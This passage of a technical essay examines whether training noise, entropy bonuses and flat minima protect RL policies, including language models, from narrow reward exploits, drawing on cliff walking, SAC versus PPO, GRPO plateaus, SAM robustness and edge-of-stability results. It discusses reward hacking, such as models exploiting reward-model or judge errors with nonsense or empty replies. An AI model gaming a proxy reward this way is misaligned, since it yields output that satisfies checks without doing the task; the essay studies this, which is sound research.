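Another commenter suggested replacing the reward of a reply with the average reward of many slightly edited copies of it. This explicitly adds a distance on actions, so it would penalize the nonsense string. It would also penalize "Answer: 12" if the edits changed the digits. A system that makes random errors when it acts gets a similar average without anyone changing the reward function.

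For example, in *Cliff Walking*, a standard test environment from the Gymnasium library, an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step, or 100 for a step into the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

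Now suppose that on 10% of its moves the agent picks one of the four directions at random. Each direction then has a 2.5% chance of coming up by accident. One wrong direction leads into the cliff from the start square and from each of the ten squares above the cliff, which makes eleven exposures on the shortest route. Ignoring detours, the chance of at least one fall is

1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%.

A 24% chance of losing 100 points is much worse than four extra steps.

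Whether an agent learns to avoid the edge depends on how it counts its own errors. SARSA and Q-learning are two algorithms that estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, they move the estimate toward different targets:

SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

Here γ discounts later rewards, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. SARSA's values therefore include the penalty for accidental falls, and it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning computes its values as if the agent will make the best move from then on, so it learns the route along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off during training. SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning it evaluates the policy the agent is following, noise included. Basic policy gradient training is also on-policy.

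The edge route's penalty shrinks to zero as the noise does. A route one row higher takes 15 moves, two more than the edge, and avoids ten of the eleven exposures. Each fall from those squares loses the agent about 106 points, counting lost progress. If the agent moves at random a fraction ε of the time, the ten exposures lose it about 10 × (ε/4) × 106 = 265ε points. This is less than the two points the edge saves when ε is under about 0.75%, so an on-policy learner with less noise than that should also choose the edge. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* gives an example from a different grid. With 20% random moves, SARSA's estimated value is 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up, toward a dangerous square. With 10%, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so the riskier move becomes the better one.

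The same thing happens when actions are continuous. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied policies that add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an intended action. Training such a policy amounts to gradient ascent on a blurred copy of the value landscape. The blurring follows the heat equation, with σ² as time.

For example, suppose that an exploit earns 10, but only within 0.1 of the right action, while honest behavior earns 4 anywhere within 2 of its own best action. With the intended action at the center of each region, the average rewards are:

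| Noise σ | Exploit | Honest behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.19 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

In cliff walking, the designer kept the noise constant, but a policy gradient method often adjusts the noise as it learns. Since expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, making the policy more deterministic usually raises it. Wang and colleagues proved that if a Gaussian policy in a given state reaches a strict local maximum over both its mean and its variance, the noise there must be zero. Similarly, a language model that gives each token of the nonsense string a 90% probability completes the string 12% of the time, while one that gives each token 99.9% completes it 98% of the time. Raising these probabilities increases the reward and makes the exploit less fragile, so training can remove the penalty that protected against the exploit.

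Noise early in training can affect which behavior the policy learns, even after the noise has shrunk. If the two regions above are far apart and σ starts at 1, the policy may settle on honest behavior, and by the time σ reaches 0.1, its samples no longer come near the exploit. This is probably the best argument that noise protects against narrow exploits. The protection depends on where training starts and how quickly the noise shrinks, and it fails if the policy finds the exploit while it is still noisy.

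The blurring can also erase narrow optima that are not exploits. Wang and colleagues found that for controlling a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, the intended solution is a spike that noise can erase. In a task where a one-legged robot must stand up, training failed with too much noise, but it also failed with too little because the unblurred landscape was too jagged to climb. Some blurring can make good solutions easier to find. In *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), more random policies smoothed the landscape and led to better solutions, even in a small grid where the experimenters could compute the gradient exactly.

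### Entropy bonuses

An *entropy bonus* pays the policy to stay random. For one decision, the objective becomes

E[R(a)] + αH(π), where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a).

The entropy H is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(R(a)/α). The landscape over action probabilities is now curved, but it still contains no distance between actions, so the bonus penalizes an optimum for containing few actions, regardless of how much reward similar actions get.

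A set of n actions that each earn r has a value of r + α log n under this objective. Suppose one exploit earns 1 and a thousand honest replies each earn 0.6. The honest replies together have a value of 0.6 + 6.9α, which exceeds the exploit's value of 1 when α is above about 0.06. If the exploit itself has a million versions, as with a judge that accepts many kinds of empty answer, its bonus is larger than that of the honest replies, and it has the higher value at every α.

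The case for entropy as protection rests on a robustness theorem. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case return over a set of reward functions close to the training reward. For one decision with N possible actions, a version of their result says that if the true reward R̃ satisfies

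Σ_a exp((R(a) − R̃(a))/α) ≤ N,

then E[R̃] ≥ E[R] − α(log N − H).

This condition allows small errors in the proxy but counts large ones exponentially more heavily. Husain and colleagues extended the idea to a wide class of penalties and showed that a policy trained with such a penalty is exactly optimal for some worst-case reward.

The guarantee is of very little use against exploits in text. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log N is about 1,082. Suppose the model's entropy is 100, or one unit per token, and rewards run from 0 to 1. With α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward is no more than 9.8 below the proxy, but the two can't differ by more than 1 anyway. With α = 0.0001, the bound falls to about 0.1, but the condition then rules out any true reward that matches the proxy except for being lower by 1 on a single reply, which is the error produced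 by an exploit that earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

Eysenbach and Levine also proved robustness to changes in the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions lead to new states. This result requires training on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original, and the protection is substantial only when the entropy coefficient is fairly large. In their demonstration, they trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the policy trained with the bonus used many routes, some of which still worked.

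Later experiments support a limited form of this robustness. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin trained ten policies at each of five entropy levels to control two chaotic systems, then added noise to the policies' observations. Robustness increased with entropy throughout on one system, but peaked at an intermediate level on the other. The entropy bonus had shrunk to zero a quarter of the way through training, so its effect on the final policies outlasted it. Early noise can similarly move a policy toward a broad optimum, where it stays after the noise is gone.

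An entropy bonus can also lead a policy away from the behavior its designers want. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two paths, where actions range from −1 to 1. The first path leads to a state where actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. The second leads to a state where every action earns −1. The first path is better for an agent that can act precisely. But when the entropy weight α is 1, the first state is worth about −0.6 with the entropy bonus included, and the second is worth about −0.3 because the agent can act randomly there without losing reward. The first state becomes the more valuable one once α falls below roughly 0.86. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus, learned to take the second path, while PPO took the first.

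Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic simulations. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, though it did better on three other tasks, including one where PPO got stuck behind a wall. At critical moments in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, only a small range of actions could prevent failure. Ignoring the entropy term wherever it distorted the estimated values too much improved SAC's performance on both. An entropy bonus therefore discourages precise behavior in general, whether that behavior is an exploit or a difficult skill.

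An entropy bonus performed poorly in the most direct test on language models. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using a learned reward model and an entropy bonus adjusted for length. A separate language model judged the summaries against reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon began to gain reward at the expense of quality, whatever the size of the bonus, while training with a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from a reference model, remained stable. At lower learning rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to beat its starting point. The smallest model improved at a lower rate, but by about as much as it did without the entropy bonus.

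Entropy tended to rise in the runs that exploited the reward model's errors and to fall in the stable ones, so staying random did not prevent exploitation in these runs. We would expect this pattern if the exploits had many versions, but Çağatan and Akgün established only a correlation and ran each setting once.

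## When narrow behavior produces sharp parameters, and when it does not

Suppose a robot chooses a single number a, such as a joint angle, and earns a reward R(a). Its policy adds no noise, so the weights θ determine the action exactly, a = μ(θ), and the return is J(θ) = R(μ(θ)). The chain rule then gives an exact relation between narrowness in a and sharpness in θ.

### The chain rule

With a single weight, differentiating the return twice gives

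J″(θ) = R″(a) μ′(θ)² + R′(a) μ″(θ).

The first term is the curvature of the reward over actions times the square of how far the action moves per unit change in the weight. The distance is squared because reward falls with the square of the distance from the top of a smooth peak, so if the same weight change moves the action twice as far, the robot loses four times as much reward. The second term contains R′(a), the slope of the reward. This term is zero at an interior optimum, where the action is at the top of a smooth peak rather than at the edge of its allowed range, because the slope there is zero.

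With many weights and several action coordinates, μ′ becomes the *policy Jacobian* M, a matrix whose entries record how much each action coordinate moves when each weight moves. At an interior optimum, the Hessian of the return is

∇²J(θ) = Mᵀ ∇²R(a) M.

Here M converts a weight change into an action change, ∇²R(a) determines how much reward that change loses, and Mᵀ converts the result back into weights. If the action is one number and the network has a million weights, this matrix has nonzero curvature in only one direction. The magnitude of that curvature is |R″(a)| times the squared length of the gradient of a with respect to the weights.

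*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) splits the Hessian of an ordinary training loss in the same way, with the network's outputs in place of the action. Many researchers ignore the extra term because it vanishes once the network fits its training data perfectly. But it matters earlier in training, because it contains all the information about how the Jacobian changes with the weights. It can also be nonzero at points like Trager and colleagues' spurious critical points, where the gradient of the reward is zero with respect to the weights but not with respect to the action.

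*Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Bahari Kordabad, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact Hessian for a deterministic policy in tasks with many steps. The long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s replaces the immediate reward, and the formula sums over the states that the policy visits. The Hessian also has an extra term, because changing the weights also changes which states come next. The paper proves that this term vanishes at the optimum if some setting of the weights produces the best possible policy. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (Bahari Kordabad, Brandner and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of Jacobian, action curvature and Jacobian to speed up training, since it equals the full Hessian at the optimum.

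Because the curvature is a sum over states, each decision contributes in proportion to how often the policy faces it. A decision that must be exactly right but comes up only once in ten thousand visits adds little to the overall sharpness.

The 2022 paper also has an example simple enough to solve by hand. A number s drifts at random, the policy pushes it back toward zero with a = −θs, and each step has a cost of ½(s² + a²). With a discount factor of 0.9, the best θ is about 0.59, and the curvature of the long-run cost over actions is 2.43 in every state. The Jacobian of the action with respect to θ is −s, so the curvature in θ is 2.43 times the discounted sum of the expected s². If the starting distance and the random drift are ten times larger, the best policy and the penalty for a given error in the action stay the same, but the curvature in θ becomes a hundred times larger.

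### Four cases

The simplest map from a weight to an action is a = cθ, where c is a fixed scale. Let the reward be a Gaussian peak of width w,

R(a) = exp(−a²/(2w²)),

so that an error of w in the action lowers the reward from 1 to 0.61. At the top, the size of the curvature is 1/w² in the action and c²/w² in θ. (The second derivatives are negative at a peak, but only their size matters here.)

The scale c determines how much the behavior changes for a given change in the parameters. If that change in behavior is small enough, the parameters can vary widely while the behavior stays within a narrow optimum.

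| Optimum | Width w | Scale c | Curvature in action | Curvature in θ | Return after θ moves by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and sharp | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| Narrow and flat | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.999998 |
| Broad and sharp | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| Broad and flat | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.999998 |

How the return changes with θ depends on the ratio w/c, which is the width of the peak in units of θ. A narrow optimum with c = 1 therefore gives the same measurements of this change as an optimum 100 times as wide with c = 100. Changing the units of the action doesn't affect the ratio, because w and c change by the same factor. For example, both grow by a factor of about 57 if we measure the joint's angle in degrees instead of radians.

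### Whether the scale is free

One could object that c is not the free choice the table makes it, because the architecture, the initial weights and the scaling of the outputs largely determine how far an action moves when the weights move, and nobody changes c by a large factor during training. If two optima have the same c, the narrower one is always sharper. An exploit with w = 0.01 would be ten thousand times as sharp as honest behavior with w = 1. The rescaling objection met a similar reply.

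This reply works when the Jacobian is about the same at both optima. But a network's Jacobian depends on its weights and on the situation, so the architecture and initialization determine it only at the start of training. For example, many control policies pass their output through tanh to keep the action between −1 and 1. If a = tanh(θ), the Jacobian is 1 − a², which is 1 at a = 0 but only 0.02 at a = 0.99. A peak of a given width in a therefore has about 2,500 times less curvature in θ at a = 0.99 than at a = 0. An exploit that needs almost full throttle would be in a much flatter region of parameter space than an equally narrow exploit that needs a moderate action.

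Engineers also change the scale on purpose. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2022) note that without rescaling the policy, different parameters often need very different step sizes. A training method that favors flatness can lower c²/w² either by finding a broader peak or by reducing c. Reducing c leaves the behavior just as narrow.

So for continuous actions, narrow optima in reward tend to produce sharp minima in parameter space if the Jacobian and the frequency of the situation are held fixed. Both can vary by factors of thousands. Language models are further from this simple case because they choose among discrete tokens, and their policies have no interior optimum of this kind.

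### A confident exploit sits on a plateau

Suppose a language model picks one of two tokens. The exploit token earns a reward of 1 and the other token earns 0. As in the earlier example of a reply with one exact tag, a single parameter z sets the probability of the exploit token through the logistic function, p = σ(z). The return is J(z) = p, with

- slope J′(z) = p(1 − p), and
- curvature J″(z) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

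The simplest policy gradient estimate, without a baseline, is 1 − p when the model samples the exploit token and 0 when it samples the other. The estimate therefore has a mean of p(1 − p), which is the true slope, and a variance of

p(1 − p)² − p²(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)³.

| z | p | Slope | Curvature | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
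| 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.096 | 0.0073 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | −0.0066 | 0.0000003 |

The landscape bends downward most sharply near p = 0.79, when the model has only partly learned the exploit. By z = 5 the curvature is about fifteen times smaller, and it keeps shrinking as the model grows more confident. A confidently learned exploit therefore lies on a plateau. Beyond p = 0.79, a preference for low curvature would favor more confidence in the exploit.

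The expected reward is linear in p, so the product of Jacobian, curvature and Jacobian is zero. All of this curvature therefore comes from the term that dropped out for the robot, which is the slope of the reward times the curvature of the logistic function. The slope never vanishes because the optimum is not interior. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* explains that a policy that sets its probabilities this way reaches the deterministic optimum only as its parameters go to infinity.

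None of the numbers in the table depends on how narrow the exploit is under edit distance.

Noise in the simplest gradient estimate can't move the policy out of this exploit, because every sample either raises z or leaves it unchanged. Most methods subtract a baseline from the reward, and *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) points out that this changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. With a baseline of p, the variance at z = 5 rises from about 0.0000003 to about 0.0065, because the rare samples of the other token now produce large updates. Those updates also raise z, since they make a token with a below-average reward less likely. For any baseline between 0 and 1, no sample lowers z. In a real network, training on other prompts could still lower it, because the prompts share weights.

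The popular method GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that when rewards are 0 or 1, this amounts to gradient ascent on roughly the arcsine of √p instead of p. For the two tokens, the slope in z is then about √(p(1 − p)), up to a constant. That is 0.08 at z = 5, about twelve times the ordinary slope, so the plateau starts at a larger z. With samples in groups of 16, about 90% of groups at z = 5 would contain only the exploit token. Those groups produce no update because all their rewards are equal.

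### Plateaus where learning has stalled

The slope is just as small at z = −5, where the model almost never picks the token that earns the reward, as at z = 5, where it almost always does. Flatness alone therefore doesn't show that training has found a solution, let alone a good one.

In this example, the slope p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved a more general version of this connection. For a model that picks tokens from a softmax distribution, the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of its sampled replies hardly vary. The rewards hardly vary when the replies are equally good or equally bad, or when the reward model gives nearly the same score to replies of different quality.

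Razin, Wang and colleagues showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that such a plateau can last. They proved that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient, so the gradient does not grow quickly after a few steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly, because the differences in score can still be tiny.

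They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model to stand in for the true reward. The reward models they used for training included five ordinary ones and one that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to different replies. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary ones. After one pass through the data, the correlation between the initial reward variance and the increase in training reward was 0.98. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. But if training with an imperfect model went on long enough, the true reward leveled off earlier and could start to fall because of reward hacking.

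Razin and colleagues doubt that plateaus around near-deterministic policies matter much for language models, because these models rarely put almost all their probability on a single reply. But a model can use the same exploit in almost every reply while varying everything else. Its diverse replies would then earn nearly the same reward, and low reward variance is enough to make the gradient vanish.

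At a flat optimum, no nearby policy earns more. On a plateau, better policies may exist, but the current policy samples the replies they favor too rarely to learn from them. Measuring curvature at one point doesn't distinguish the two cases, but scoring replies that the policy would not have written itself helps. At z = −5, this would immediately reveal a token that earns 1 instead of 0.

Ordinary policy gradient training can even move a policy away from the better action. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a mediocre action can take exponentially long to leave it. For example, if three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.95 and 0.049, the average reward is 0.856. The middle action is slightly better than average, and the policy picks it so often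 that its parameter rises about 290 times as fast as that of the best action. The probability of the best action therefore falls at first, even though each sample of that action would raise it.

The trap preserves honest behavior if the action that earns 0.9 is honest and the action that earns 1 is a rare exploit, and it preserves the exploit if the roles are reversed. Mei and Osband's remedy weights each term of the gradient by the action's advantage times its surprisal, which is larger for less probable actions. This would help a policy leave a mediocre exploit, but also leave honest behavior for a rare exploit that earns more.

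### From flat weights to robust actions

The optimistic argument holds only if a narrow exploit must be sharp in the weights or, equivalently, if flat weights guarantee behavior that tolerates small changes. Lee and Yoon claim to prove a theorem of the second kind, so their paper bears more directly on the argument than most work on flatness.

They assume a Gaussian policy, which adds noise with a fixed covariance to a mean action μ_θ(s). Write E for the size of weight change up to which the return stays exactly the same, and Δ for the corresponding size of action change. The theorem says that a flat maximum gives an action robust policy with

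Δ ≤ ‖M‖E + O(E²),

where ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of the policy Jacobian, meaning the farthest that a weight change of length 1 can move the mean action.

The proof takes a weight change ε of length at most E. To first order, this shifts the mean action by δ = Mε, whose length is at most ‖M‖E. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian policy has the same effect as adding δ to every action it samples. The weight change doesn't affect the return, so neither does the shift δ. Lee and Yoon conclude that the return is the same for *every* action shift of length up to about ‖M‖E.

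That conclusion does not follow. The proof covers only the shifts that some small weight change can produce, and the inequality gives an upper bound on the radius in action space. Guaranteeing robustness requires a lower bound, because a radius of almost zero also satisfies the inequality.

A policy with two action coordinates shows the problem. Let a₁ = θ₁ and a₂ = 0.001θ₂, and ignore the policy's noise. The reward is 1 if a₁ is between −1 and 1 and a₂ is between −0.001 and 0.001, and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, every weight change of length up to 1 keeps the full reward, so E = 1. A shift of 0.002 in a₂ loses all the reward, but since ‖M‖ = 1, the proof implies that the policy tolerates any action shift of length up to 1.

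The true radius here is 0.001, the *smallest* singular value of M times E. A valid guarantee would use this quantity. If the smallest singular value σ_min is positive, then to first order some weight change of length at most ‖δ‖/σ_min produces any given action shift δ. Every shift of length up to about σ_min E is then harmless, which gives

Δ ≥ σ_min E, to first order.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a similar condition for a different purpose. The Jacobian of the policy with respect to the parameters has full rank, so for any desired change of policy there is a direction in parameter space that produces it.

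This condition is hard to meet in a large network. Lee and Yoon's definition of robustness allows a different shift at every time step, so a single weight change would have to produce the whole sequence of shifts. The relevant Jacobian therefore covers all the visited states. If the network represents two states almost identically, pushing the action left in one and right in the other takes a very large weight change, and σ_min is close to zero. If the visited states have more action coordinates in total than the network has weights, σ_min is exactly zero.

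The definition of flatness is also stricter than it looks, because Gaussian noise blurs the reward, and a blurred function can't be exactly constant over a region unless it is constant everywhere. So if there is a single decision and the weights can move its mean action in every direction, an exactly flat maximum can exist only if all actions are equally good. Ackermann and colleagues extend the theorem to the accuracy of proxy rewards. They avoid this problem by allowing the return to drop slightly, but they keep the upper bound on the radius.

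In an appendix, Lee and Yoon list ways to keep the Jacobian small, including weight decay, gradient clipping and bounded activation functions, and suggest that SAM also does so. A smaller Jacobian would make the reward flatter with respect to the weights without making the behavior more robust. If a = cθ, a flat radius of E in the parameters corresponds to a radius of cE in the actions. Reducing c by a factor of 1,000 lets E grow by the same factor, but the policy tolerates the same errors in its actions as before.

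### What the robot experiments found

Lee and Yoon's experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Lee and Yoon combined SAM with PPO by taking SAM's uphill step of length ρ on the PPO loss at each update. The trajectories come from the original policy, so the method only approximates the return of the policy with the shifted weights.

The main tests used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which run or walk on two legs, and Hopper, which hops on one. The researchers trained each method five times without disturbances and averaged 100 test runs for each evaluation. They then tested the robots with Gaussian noise added to the actions, a torso 20% heavier, or 12% less friction with the ground. For the reward test, they instead added noise to the rewards during training and evaluated the policy without it. The table gives the average return without and with each change.

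| Change | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, σ = 0.2 | PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
| | SAM + PPO | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| | SAM + PPO | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | PPO | 4,723 → 4,774 | 3,075 → 1,580 | 4,996 → 4,756 |
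| | SAM + PPO | 6,562 → 6,539 | 3,500 → 2,728 | 5,073 → 5,134 |
| Reward noise, σ = 0.1 | PPO | 4,820 → 3,688 | 3,150 → 2,945 | 4,780 → 2,204 |
| | SAM + PPO | 6,530 → 5,990 | 3,505 → 3,377 | 5,120 → 4,226 |

Under action noise, policies trained with SAM kept 76% of their return on HalfCheetah, compared with 31% for those trained without it. SAM also did well against two methods designed for robustness. One of them, RARL, which trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot, performed about as well as SAM with a heavier torso. Under action noise on Walker2d, however, RARL kept 19% of its return, compared with 40% for SAM. RARL also needed about four times as much training time as SAM to reach a return of 3,000 on Hopper.

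The policies trained with SAM were also flatter. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d, and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. In the navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, ordinary PPO took the shortest route and passed close to the obstacles, while the SAM policy kept a safer distance. At least in that task, training for flatness led to broader behavior.

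These results fit the idea that narrow behavior produces sharp parameters when the architecture is the same. They don't show that flatness caused the robustness, because SAM also raised the return without any disturbance (by 37% on HalfCheetah in the action-noise test). Some of its advantage may come from learning the task better. Lee and Yoon also didn't measure the Jacobian, so it is unclear how much of the drop in curvature came from broader optima and how much from actions that respond less to the weights.

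The reward test has limited relevance to exploits because the noise it adds has a mean of zero. That noise averages out over many samples and leaves the best policy unchanged. An exploit earns too much reward every time the policy uses it, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

The reporting also has some problems. Lee and Yoon repeated the tests with TRPO, another policy gradient algorithm, and found a similar benefit under action noise. But the TRPO results for mass and friction match the PPO results digit for digit on all three robots, so they can't count as independent evidence. The appendix gives the best value of ρ as 0.01 in one place and 0.05 in another, although it describes training with 0.05 as unstable.

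Two small tests used discrete actions, which are closer to a language model's choice of tokens. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the policy's scores before converting them into probabilities. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the return fell from 500 to 464 with PPO and to 481 with SAM. On LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, it fell from 200 to 175 with PPO and to 188 with SAM. A policy can resist this kind of noise just by being confident, whether or not the action it prefers is an exploit. In the two-token example, lowering z by 0.2 reduces the probability of the preferred token from 0.62 to 0.57 if z starts at 0.5, but only from 0.993 to 0.992 if z starts at 5.

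## What gradient training penalizes

SAM is designed to find flat weights. The optimistic argument depends on ordinary gradient training favoring them too, without an added term. Researchers have found three mechanisms that roughly do this. They come from the length of each training step, the instability of steps that are too long for the local curvature, and random noise in the gradient. Each disfavors a different quantity, and all three appear in the two-weight network w₂w₁x.

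Suppose this network trains on the single input 1 with target y, so its error is g = w₁w₂ − y and its loss is ½g². A step of gradient descent with step size η subtracts ηgw₂ from w₁ and ηgw₁ from w₂. Squaring the new weights shows that every step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by

1 − η²g².

With y = 1, the sharpness at a perfect fit is w₁² + w₂², and the flattest perfect fit has equal weights. Unless the steps are enormous, training evens out the weights until the error reaches zero.

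### Finite steps penalize steepness

If the steps were infinitely short, the weights would follow a smooth downhill path, called gradient flow, and w₁² − w₂² would never change. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out how the length of real steps changes this path.

One step changes the weights by −η∇L. Gradient flow over the same time changes them by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. The step therefore behaves like a flow with an extra pull of −½ηH∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so a penalty of (η/4)‖∇L‖² would produce exactly this pull. To this order of accuracy, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of a modified loss:

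L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The quantity that finite steps penalize is therefore the steepness of the loss, not its curvature. In the two-weight network, the modified loss is

½g²[1 + (η/2)(w₁² + w₂²)].

The penalty is larger where w₁² + w₂² is larger, which bends the path of training toward flatter solutions. But it affects only the path, because it is zero at every perfect fit. Once training has reached (10, 0.1), nothing pulls it toward (1, 1). Barrett and Dherin proved that the original and modified losses have the same global minima, and that the penalty does not help training escape from a local minimum.

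The effect is also tiny in this example. A run that starts at (2, 0) with a step size of 0.01 reduces w₁² − w₂² from 4 to about 3.995. In experiments with image classifiers, Barrett and Dherin found flatter solutions and lower test error at larger learning rates, although large learning rates also introduce the second mechanism.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives the same penalty for full-batch gradient descent and extends the method to training on small batches. But the penalty does not carry over to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) reports that the corresponding term for Adam involves roughly the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This term typically impedes the reduction of that sum, but it can penalize the sum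 instead, depending on the settings and the stage of training.

### Long steps put a ceiling on curvature

The second mechanism does depend on curvature. For a loss of ½Sx², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS at every step. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, the factor is −0.5, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. With S = 250, the factor is −1.5, and x moves further away at each step. The boundary is S = 2/η, which here is 200. One might therefore expect training to stay where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is safely below 2/η.

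Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured this eigenvalue, the sharpness, during training on the full dataset. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising. In one image classifier trained with extremely short steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With ordinary steps, it rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss jumped up and down over short periods but fell over long ones. When the researchers cut the step size partway through a run, raising 2/η from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until it reached the new value.

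This result undermines the premise that gradient training tends toward flat solutions. Below the ceiling, training usually makes the weights sharper. The exception in these experiments was classifiers with cross-entropy loss, whose sharpness fell late in training as their predictions became more confident. Without the ceiling, sharpness might be ten times higher, but the engineer sets the ceiling by choosing the step size. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization, and wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way. It is also unclear why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier theories mostly assumed this rise without specifying its mechanism.

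The two-weight network shows why training doesn't always diverge at the ceiling. With η = 0.5 the ceiling is 4, and the solution (2, 0.5) has a sharpness of 4.25. If the weights start very close to this solution, the error changes sign at every step and grows by about 12% each time. But a larger error also makes w₁² − w₂² shrink faster. By the time the error reaches about 0.2, the weights are close enough in size that nearby solutions have a sharpness below 4, and the error then shrinks toward zero.

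Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the same feedback in large networks. When the weights swing by a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, the average gradient gains an extra term of ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness, so the swings act as a penalty on sharpness. Below the ceiling this penalty is zero. At the ceiling its strength adjusts until it exactly cancels the tendency to sharpen. On average, training there follows the loss downhill, minus the part of each step that would push the sharpness above 2/η. This description accurately predicted the long-run path of training across several architectures. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss was only slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow below the ceiling, and it failed at the ceiling.

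For other optimizers, the ceiling has a different value or applies to a different quantity. With the standard form of momentum, which carries over a fraction β of each step into the next, the ceiling is (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 that is 3.8/η, nearly twice the ceiling for gradient descent. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also studied a simple adaptive optimizer that divides its step size by √ν, where ν is a running average of the squared gradient norm. In that case ηS/√ν settled at 2, while the ordinary eigenvalues of the Hessian evolved freely. Such optimizers still move toward regions of lower curvature to some extent, because their oscillations have the same effect as those of gradient descent. *The Road Taken* (2026) writes the usual thresholds for many optimizers as a product of the learning rate, the curvature after any such rescaling, and sometimes a factor for momentum, but finds that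 real training deviates systematically from them. The ceiling therefore doesn't determine the raw curvature of a model trained with Adam.

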